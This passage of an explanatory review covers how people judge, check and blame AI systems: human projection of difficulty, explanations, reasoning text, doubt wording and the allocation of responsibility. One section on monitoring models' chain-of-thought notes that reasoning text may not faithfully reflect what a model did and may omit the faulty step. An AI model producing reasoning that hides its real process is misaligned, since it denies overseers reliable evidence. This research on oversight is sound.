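In both studies, deference was more closely associated with judged intelligence than with attributed feeling or a humanlike body. Intelligence is different from intent, but the ratings mix the two. The intelligence scale that Colombatto and colleagues used includes memory and knowing, which are signs of competence, but also choosing, deciding and planning, which come close to intent. Someone who rated ChatGPT highly on the scale might have believed that it knows a lot, that it makes its own choices, or both.

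These beliefs could affect checking in different ways. If the claims manager thinks the model is clever, she will expect its clause numbers to be right and may not look them up. If she thinks it means something by what it writes, she may look for the reason behind an odd clause when she notices one. She could hold either belief without the other, since people rely on a calculator without thinking it means anything, and try to work out what a confused trainee had in mind without expecting the trainee to be right.

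*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* measured something closer to the second belief. Its 59 participants read short exchanges in Chinese. In one, somebody says they ate fried chicken all day and is told that they eat so healthily. Some participants believed a person had written the replies, and others believed an AI companion had. When a reply did not fit the statement before it, they classified it as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. They chose irony less often when they thought an AI had written the reply, and their brain responses to these replies were also weaker. If reviewers read a model's drafts this way, they should be less inclined to invent a good reason for a strange clause.

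It is unclear how easily a description can change such beliefs. Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 people either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described the technology in either humanlike or computational terms, and found no effect.

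### Expecting a machine to fail where people do

A manager who thinks of the model as a junior colleague may also expect it to make a junior colleague's mistakes. She would then check the letters about complicated exclusions and wave through the simple ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this tendency human projection and describe it with a formula:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

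λ runs from 0, where people know what is hard for the machine, to 1, where they assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the machine.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, answered about 82% correctly and did about as well on the hardest problems as on the easiest. But the 911 people who predicted its answers overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected it to get around 90% right, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected only 65%.

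A separate group of 222 people predicted other people's answers, and their expectations fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as expectations for ChatGPT did. This could mean that people only half project human difficulty onto machines. Dreyfuss and Raux think the gap comes partly from a belief that machines are better at mathematics, because the expectations of the most optimistic tenth of this group fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as expectations for ChatGPT.

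People do not apply all their expectations of humans to machines, though. Earlier brain research, which the irony paper reviews, suggests that readers expect a language model to get facts wrong but grammar right, a combination few people would expect from a colleague.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether presenting an AI as humanlike increases projection. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a name and a humanlike logo, which the instructions described in the active voice. Others saw a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. After 60 practice problems, participants assigned ten easy and ten hard problems to either the AI or a person. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which had an expected score of 14.4 correct answers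 out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving it all of them.

Among participants introduced to Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of those given the black-box description. The two groups had only 59 and 58 people, but an earlier sample of 309 showed a difference in the same direction. In that sample, however, the black-box description did not lead more people to the best choice. The researchers thought this was because participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they made the difficulty clearer in the second sample.

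This is one of the few experiments in which a humanlike presentation changed how much people relied on a machine where it was weaker than a person. But the experiment changed several things at once. Calling a system a black box warns people that its behaviour is hard to predict, so the description may have made participants cautious rather than making Morgan seem like an agent. Participants also assigned work instead of reviewing it.

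Projection can also affect trust after an error. The same researchers showed 905 current or prospective parents real answers from a parenting chatbot, three useful and two useless. One group saw useless answers that a person who misunderstood the question might give, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked for the best brand. The other group saw stranger ones, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. The strange answers were no less useful, but they reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy about 80% more than the humanlike ones did, and fewer people went on to use it. A reviewer who reacted this way might be less vigilant with a system whose mistakes look human, even if it makes as many as a system whose mistakes look strange.

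### When errors on easy tasks made little difference

A later experiment partly contradicts these results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned $0.50 each time it succeeded.

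More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two papers' results may conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux found that seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered people's expectations only about 5 percentage points more than seeing it fail a hard one. With a prize of $0.50, a 5-point drop in the chance of success is worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues' results are compatible with a difference of that size. Their participants also saw all ten attempts and a summary, so they could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams without guessing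 from a single failure.

Beliefs may have shifted even though bids did not. People's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell somewhat more after easy errors than after hard ones, although the published p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People new to these systems may rely more on human difficulty to judge AI errors than people who have already heard that AI fails at simple things.

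### Checking the wrong half

Suppose the claims manager has 20 letters and time to check ten. Ten are hard for people because they involve several exclusions, and the other ten are easy. The model has made four errors in the 20 letters. She checks the ten hard letters and finds every error they contain.

| Where the four errors are | Errors caught by checking the ten hard letters | Average caught by checking ten letters at random |
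|---|---|---|
| All in the hard letters | 4 | 2 |
| Two in the hard letters, two in the easy ones | 2 | 2 |
| All in the easy letters | 0 | 2 |

Her strategy works perfectly if the model makes mistakes on the same letters people do. If the errors are spread evenly, she catches no more of them than if she had picked letters at random. If they are all in the easy letters, she misses every one, however carefully she reads the others.

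In practice she would also miss some errors in the letters she checks, probably more in the hard ones. Suppose she catches 60% of the errors in hard letters and 90% in easy ones. If errors are spread evenly across the letters, she would do better to check the easy ones, where she would catch 1.8 errors on average, compared with 1.2 in the hard ones.

Her records could hide the problem. If she opens only the hard letters, she will find errors only there, which will seem to confirm that the model makes errors mainly on hard letters. She would have to open some easy letters too to see whether they also contain errors.

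None of these experiments tested how reviewers choose what to check. People who expect a machine to fail on hard tasks will plausibly check those first, but a tired reviewer might start with the easy letters because they take less time.

### Whether models fail where people do

How harmful this strategy is depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux recorded flat performance in a 2023 version of ChatGPT that newer models have since replaced, and they warn against treating this result as a general rule.

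In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Unlike in the mathematics results, accuracy fell clearly as tasks became harder for people. But the models still made mistakes on very easy tasks, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. People judging the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and are now obsolete too.

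Research on newer models also finds a partial match between the problems people get wrong and those models get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models tend to fail on the same everyday reasoning problems. The match was closest for a small model, gemma-4-12b, which got 61% right, and looser for GPT-5.2, which got 87% right. People averaged 71%. A reviewer's sense of what is hard may therefore become a worse guide to a model's errors as models improve, because the few errors that remain need not be the ones a person would make.

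*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, found that agreement between human markers on a question did not predict how closely a language model's marks would match theirs. Human markers disagree when a question or its marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas models often make mistakes because of things like children's spelling. The paper warns practitioners against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

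Even the settings can change where a model fails. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' results with ten years of students' results on the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam. How closely the models' failures matched the students' varied by model family, and giving a model more computation for reasoning changed which problems it solved as well as how many. The claims manager could learn over several months where her model tends to go wrong, and then find that an update or a new setting has moved the errors to letters she no longer checks.

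## Explanations read as reasons or as mechanisms

A reviewer who cannot tell from a task's difficulty where a system will fail can ask for an explanation of each decision. When a self-driving car brakes near a cyclist, the same event could be described as "it braked because it wanted to let the cyclist pass" or "it braked because the detector's score crossed a threshold". The first explanation gives a reason, which fits the intentional stance, and the second describes a mechanism, which fits the design stance.

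The stated purpose lets a reviewer check the goal. If the car stopped on a railway crossing to let a cyclist pass, she can see that this was the wrong goal there, even though every component worked. The threshold explanation would not reveal this error, because the score did cross the threshold, but it lets her check the steps. She can look up the score, compare it with the threshold and see what was in front of the camera. If the "cyclist" was a picture on the side of a van, the camera record will show a mistake that she could not detect from the stated purpose.

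### Purposes for a self-driving car

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studied which explanations people prefer. Fifty-four people first watched short animated videos of a car doing something like stopping at a crossing or braking when a ball rolled into the road. Each person saw seven of 14 scenarios and wrote about the car's behaviour in response to four prompts. One asked for a plain description. The others asked why the car took these actions to reach its goal, how the scenario had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions, for quality and trust.

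Raters judged the explanations about goals and those about influences about equally good, and both slightly better than those about possible changes. The prompts affected trust even less. But whatever the prompt, explanations that raters thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions tended to score highest for both quality and trust. The same people gave all of these scores, so someone who liked an explanation may have marked it highly on everything.

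The people who wrote the explanations had seen only a video, so their explanations of what influenced the car were about pedestrians and road markings. Nobody rated an explanation about a detector's score, so the study does not show that people prefer explanations about purposes over explanations about inner workings.

Half of the writers read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only about a "car". The difference in wording did not affect how good raters found the explanations or how much they thought these referred to goals. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily describe machines in terms of beliefs and intentions. But the raters all answered questions about a "self-driving car", so the comparison shows only that the label did not noticeably change what people wrote, not whether readers accept a purpose more readily when the driver is human.

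The explanations people prefer may not help them catch errors. For the trust question, raters judged whether the explanation let them tell when to trust the car and when not to. Overseers need a similar ability, but the researchers did not test whether raters had it. They also leave open whether purposes help people predict what a car will do. They cite earlier research on simpler systems, where people predicted decisions better after reading what would have changed those decisions. Raters in the driving study liked this kind of explanation least. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, also found that people's trust did not always follow the quality of the answers.

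### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how often people accepted wrong answers when an AI system expressed doubt in the first person or impersonally. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw no such phrases. The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

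People answered 63.9% of the questions correctly when the AI expressed no doubt, 72.8% when it expressed doubt in the first person, and 67.9% when it expressed doubt impersonally. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the no-doubt group, but the first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly from each other. People without the AI scored highest, at 74.2%.

In an exploratory analysis of overreliance, people who saw no expressions of doubt accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers, whereas people without the AI reached the same wrong answers only 35% of the time. The table shows the results for the two groups that saw some doubt.

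| Wording | Wrong answers accepted, no doubt expressed | Wrong answers accepted, doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 67% | 52% |

The impersonal phrase affected the answer it introduced more than the first-person phrase did. The first-person phrase seems to have made people warier of the whole system, including answers that expressed no doubt. Consistent with this, people who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system (2.91 against 3.36 out of 5) and more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%). The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or hard questions.

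The word "I" may therefore have helped people see where the weakness lay. All three groups rated the system about equally humanlike, so there is no sign that the word worked by making people see a mind in the system. First-person wording can also increase reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's", compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

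### Explanations that talked people out of right answers

In He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone. Then they saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots or a chatbot run by a language model. The explanations all described mechanisms, such as which details of the application counted most or what small change would have reversed the prediction.

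| Group | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot that asked about the user's own criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Language-model chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. Accuracy did not change significantly, partly because people also accepted more good advice, so an employer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overreliance.

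A mechanism-based explanation therefore does not protect overseers by itself. Presenting the same explanations in a scripted chat instead of a dashboard made no significant difference, but people who used the language-model chatbot gave up significantly more right answers than dashboard users. He et al. suggest that the chatbot's fluent replies made the explanations seem more plausible. They added the chatbot as a follow-up outside their preregistration, and they report no measure of whether people saw it as an agent.

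People who used the language-model chatbot also averaged 62 minutes, while those who saw only the advice averaged 22. Like the inspectors who uncovered the defects Panda had missed but didn't report them, they may have spent time on the right material without examining it critically.

The exact percentages are doubtful. People who saw only the advice switched in 31% of all disagreements, but the table implies they switched in 43% when the advice was wrong and 35% when it was right. The overall rate would normally lie between the two. Perhaps the researchers scored people who never faced one of these situations as zero, which would lower both columns. But such scoring would not easily explain the large differences between groups, since everyone gave their first answers without advice.

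### Reading reasoning text as thought

Conversation may encourage people to read an explanation as somebody's reasons. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that language is one of the strongest signs of an agent. In an experiment they describe, one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a fur-covered box that beeped in reply. When the box turned, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. Reinecke and colleagues expect fluent chatbots to have a similar effect and so make inaccuracies harder to notice, but they present no new data.

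This matters for models that write a long passage before answering, often in the style of a person thinking aloud. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. Developers typically train such models by rewarding correct final answers, so the training does not require the earlier steps to make sense. A model may write "aha" without having had a sudden insight, because people write it in such passages.

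Their main evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether a trained model's steps were valid. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths.

They then trained models on examples in which they had swapped the steps between mazes, so the text had nothing to do with the maze it accompanied. These models found correct paths about as often as before, or more often. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. The length of the text was also a poor guide. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long passages for a grid with no walls and failed to solve it.

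These experiments show that intermediate text can improve a model's answers without describing how to reach them. They do not show that text from large language models is usually meaningless, since these models are trained on human writing in which the steps do matter. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people may be able to interpret some passages, but think this may be accidental and could fade as developers train models more heavily on final answers.

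The opposing view is that the text is often usable evidence of what a model is doing, even if it is not a faithful record of thought. Korbak and colleagues, whom Kambhampati's group cite, have urged developers to keep it readable so that people can monitor their models. For monitoring, the text only has to be a better guide to the model's behaviour than no text. If the claims manager's model writes that it will use the 2019 policy, and the customer bought hers in 2023, the manager knows where to look for a mistake, whether or not that sentence caused the wrong citation. But a passage with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the letter is right, because the model may have left out the step that went wrong.

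The practical disagreement is over whether developers should give up some accuracy to keep a model's text readable. Kambhampati and colleagues would let models write whatever improves their answers and have users or separate software check the result. They point out that when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, retrained a model to stop mixing English and Chinese, the model lost some accuracy. Their proposal would make little difference to a reviewer who can easily check the answer, but a reviewer who can't would lose some of the few clues she has.

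### Whether the text helps people find errors

Members of the same research group tested this with people who could not easily check the answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five experimental groups had 25 people. The last column of the table gives sensitivity (d′), roughly calculated from the published rates.

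| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the same share of wrong answers with the full reasoning text as without it, and slightly fewer with the summary. Only the one-sided argument raised that share. The table therefore does not support the study's conclusion that such text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Nor does it support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as showing that people accept more wrong answers when they see reasoning text. The full text did make people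 accept more right answers, which partly supports the view that it contains usable evidence.

This benefit is limited for an overseer because the text reduced false alarms without helping people catch more errors. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance. The differences in sensitivity are also too uncertain to rank the explanations.

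People judged answers more accurately when they found the full reasoning text unhelpful. In those cases they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. Wrong answers seem to have come with confusing text more often, so confusion was a useful warning, but feeling that they understood the text did not help them much.

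In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's step-by-step reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw one situation, shown in a picture and described in words. They read the AI's judgment of whether it was morally acceptable, along with its reasoning, and then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations without a planted error.

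Some people may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to mention. But Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in explanations from six models, so the errors people are worst at noticing may be the ones they encounter most often. People who missed an error agreed with the model and trusted it about as much as people who read error-free reasoning.

A confident tone made people flag fewer explanations (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for a neutral tone) but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as weaker error detection. But the averages appear to include error-free explanations, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Everyone in the experiment saw some reasoning, so the results can't show whether people would have been better at judging the AI without any.

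In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning text, most participants said that understanding the text made them more confident, but some became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly checking itself. Because the questions were easy, participants judged nearly all the answers correctly however the text was displayed, so the study provides little evidence about error catching.

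### A wrong goal and a faulty step

None of these studies compared how many planted errors people caught with purpose-based explanations and with mechanism-based ones. But each kind lets a reviewer check different things, which suggests where it should help. For example, the claims manager's model might explain a refusal by writing, "I cited clause 14 because I wanted to show that the policy excludes flood damage." If the customer's claim was for a burst pipe, the manager can see without opening the policy that the model pursued the wrong goal.

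If the customer did claim for a flood but clause 14 is about theft, the same explanation is misleading. Its stated purpose, to show that the policy excludes flood damage, is sensible and may be accurate, but it might not help the manager find the error. If it convinces her, she may not look up clause 14. Park's participants had most trouble with this sort of gap, where the reasoning sounded complete but lacked a necessary step.

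A mechanism-based explanation, such as "clause 14 was the closest match in a search of the 2019 policy", would let her check whether 2019 is the right year and whether the clause covers floods. But it would not reveal that the model had misunderstood the claim, and people can read plenty of such detail and still follow bad advice, as He's participants did. To catch both kinds of error, she would need to compare the model's stated purpose with the customer's claim and its citation with the policy.

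## Who is blamed when the machine is wrong

Suppose the claims manager makes both comparisons and still approves a letter that cites the wrong clause. The insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer complains, and people start asking whose fault it was. How carefully the manager reads the next letter could depend on whom she expects them to blame.

When something goes wrong, people usually ask who caused the harm, whether that person intended or foresaw it, and who could have prevented it. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) reports that when an AI misclassified something, how much people blamed each party depended on how far they thought that party was obliged and able to prevent the error. The manager did not write the letter or intend the mistake, but checking was her job and she could have opened the policy.

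A machine is harder to judge in this way. The model plainly caused the wrong citation, but it is debatable whether it foresaw or intended anything, and nobody can usefully punish it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that AI systems cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. Some philosophers worry about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. In experiments, people blame machines anyway, though usually less than they blame humans.

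### A robot that knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 US adults a short story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered, while in others a dry season left many people ill.

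Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. People also thought the robot knew roughly as much as the employee and had as little desire to pollute.

Stuart and Kneer then offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour these for the robot, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants meant "knew" literally. But participants rated each wording separately, so they could agree with both, since anyone who knows something also has information about it.

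When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee, the company, or a robot whose fertiliser had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look past the robot for a human who is truly responsible. The evidence for this is thin. Each version of the story had only about 43 readers, and the difference in blame between the harmful and harmless robots was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not. The researchers also asked only about Jarvis, so they could not see whether participants blamed someone else instead.

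### Giving the AI a mind

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) measured how much mind people saw in an AI and then tried to change that perception. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, such as software that put high-status people first in the queue for vaccines. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, assigning the AI about 8% on average. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 less for the company.

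In the second study, with 163 participants, the vaccine software was described either as a plain program or as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and likes Star Wars. The third study, with 101 participants, was about a video filter that let a three-year-old watch violent clips. Some participants read that the filter was called Tony, liked to play the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". This is one of the few experiments in which participants were told directly that a system had intentions, although the same description also gave the system a name and a hobby.

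Both descriptions made people see more mind in the AI and blame it more. Tony received 10% of the responsibility and the unnamed filter 6%. This difference is significant only in the one-sided test that Joo used; the two-sided p-value would be about 0.09. Even Tony received less responsibility than any of the human parties.

### Does the machine's blame come off the human's share?

Asking people to divide 100% of the blame cannot show whether blaming the AI more leads them to blame others less, because any point given to the AI must be taken from somebody else. The managers who divided accountability for ALEX-3's documents faced the same constraint. Separate ratings are more informative because participants can blame the AI more without having to lower their ratings of anyone else.

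In Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* (2023), 145 participants read about accidents in factories, hospitals and other places, in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" had injured someone. Nothing else in the stories differed. Participants rated how much agency the machine had, meaning abilities such as self-control, and how far it was to blame. They separately rated a human manager who was responsible for safety.

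Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants about a driver at a junction in poor visibility. The car had an AI assistant, switched either on or off, that could warn of approaching traffic either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The main study had 746 participants, and a follow-up with 194 used a warning system without AI instead. The table shows how blame or responsibility changed in these experiments and in Joo's. The driving results are for stories that ended in a crash.

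| What changed | Scale | Change for the machine | Change for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video filter described as having a mind | Shares of 100% | +4 | Company −6, programmer +3, AI management team −1 |
| Vaccine software described as having a mind | 1 to 7, rated separately | +0.67 | Company +0.41, programmer +0.35 |
| "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | 1 to 7, rated separately | +0.29 | Safety manager +0.03 |
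| AI driving assistant on instead of off | −100 to 100, rated separately | +47 | Driver −28 |
| Non-AI warning system on instead of off | −100 to 100, rated separately | −14 | Driver −17 |

When people could rate each party separately, making the machine seem more like an agent increased the blame it received but did not detectably reduce the blame on the humans. The increases for the company and the programmer in the vaccine study could easily be chance. The safety manager's result is more precise, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.15. Dawtry and Callan found the same pattern in a later study of a military robot that killed a civilian. People blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they did not blame the humans responsible for it any less.

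People blamed the driver less when the AI assistant was on, but switching on the non-AI system also lowered the driver's rating, by 17 points. Longin and colleagues report that this second fall was not significant in their main statistical model, yet its interval runs from about 6 to 29 points and overlaps with the interval for the AI assistant, about 17 to 38. Drivers may therefore have received less blame because they had help of any kind. The only clear effect of the AI label was on how much people blamed the machine, so the figures for the driver do not clearly support the paper's conclusion that people share responsibility between human and machine only when AI is involved.

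Participants described both kinds of assistant as tools, and they held a talking assistant no more responsible than a vibrating wheel. They may have held the AI responsible without seeing it as much of an agent, though the researchers suspect participants attributed some intention to it.

Other experiments suggest that blame depends more on what each party did than on what it is. Across the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people judged cases where a human and a machine had acted independently, and they blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. But people do not divide a fixed total of blame. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), students judged automation failures as an outside auditor might, and the responsibility they gave operators, developers and the AI added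 up to more than 100%.

*Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) covers the situation closest to the claims manager's. Its 48 participants read about an analyst working with an AI, and those who believed more strongly that automation is nearly perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. That belief is about the machine's reliability, not its aims. The study was also small, and it measured these beliefs without changing them.

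### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall too heavily on people. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

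People seem to blame humans in this way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked about drivers who had to take over suddenly when the automation failed. According to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises a survey of almost 5,000 people, who also blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes.

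Having the option to take control can be enough to attract blame. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blamed a human more when the system had a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. The claims manager's "approve" button works like a manual mode. If her employer sends her 400 letters a day, she cannot check them all, but an outsider will see only that she could have stopped the wrong one.

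*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested whether better-designed oversight changes this. Its 260 participants read about an AI triage system that gave a patient too low a priority, after which the patient died. In some versions a nurse had to authorise each decision ("in the loop"), in others the nurse stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop"), and in the rest the system ran alone. Ratings of the nurse's responsibility were about the same in the first two versions and differed greatly only when the system ran alone. Ratings of the AI hardly changed across the versions.

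A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control. It had to respond reliably to the considerations that people would think decisive, and someone who understood its limits had to be answerable for it. When the system did not meet these conditions, people held the hospital's IT staff and board, who had designed and bought it, significantly more responsible. How responsible they held the nurse who had to use it did not differ significantly.

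### Radiologists before mock juries

Mock-juror experiments test whether a jury would hold a professional liable for missing something an AI had found. In the study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about radiologists being sued for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

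So the AI's failure did little to protect the radiologist. The fall from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, with at most about 260 people per group. But participants were asked only whether the radiologist was liable, and could not assign blame to the AI or the hospital.

The extra blame when the AI found the bleed may be justified. If the AI flagged the bleed, then the bleed was detectable and the radiologist had a warning, and both facts bear on whether the harm was foreseeable and preventable. The driver who has no time to react is in a different position. Hindsight may also add to the blame. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that an abnormality looks obvious to jurors once someone has pointed it out, which makes it hard to persuade them that missing it was excusable. But participants in every version knew that the bleed was there,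 so hindsight alone cannot explain the extra blame when the AI flagged it.

Telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan also reduced liability. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and, once they learn that it makes errors, sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it. But in this version the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps participants took the error rate as a sign that such bleeds are easy to miss.

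In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who overruled an AI's correct warning of a bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors' judgments depended partly on how the radiologist had read the scan. They seem to have given credit for visible care, although the experiment did not test their reasons.

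### From blame to the next review

Misplaced blame could affect later error catching in several ways, such as by weakening the incentive to check. Suppose one letter in 20 is wrong, and the claims manager expects 10 units of blame for each wrong letter she lets through. Checking a letter thoroughly then spares her half a unit on average. If she minds the effort as much as 0.4 units of blame, she will check. But if she expects 40% of the blame to shift to the model, checking spares her only 0.3 units and is no longer worth the effort. Her incentive stays the same if people blame the model without blaming her any less.

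No experiment has tested this whole chain. In the blame studies, onlookers judged someone else, and the studies did not measure what reviewers expected or how many errors they caught. In the AI-employee experiment, managers at some firms took less accountability and caught fewer errors, but they divided the accountability after the review. The best support for the last step comes from Cymek's monitoring experiment, where people who shared the job missed more failures unless they expected feedback on their own performance.

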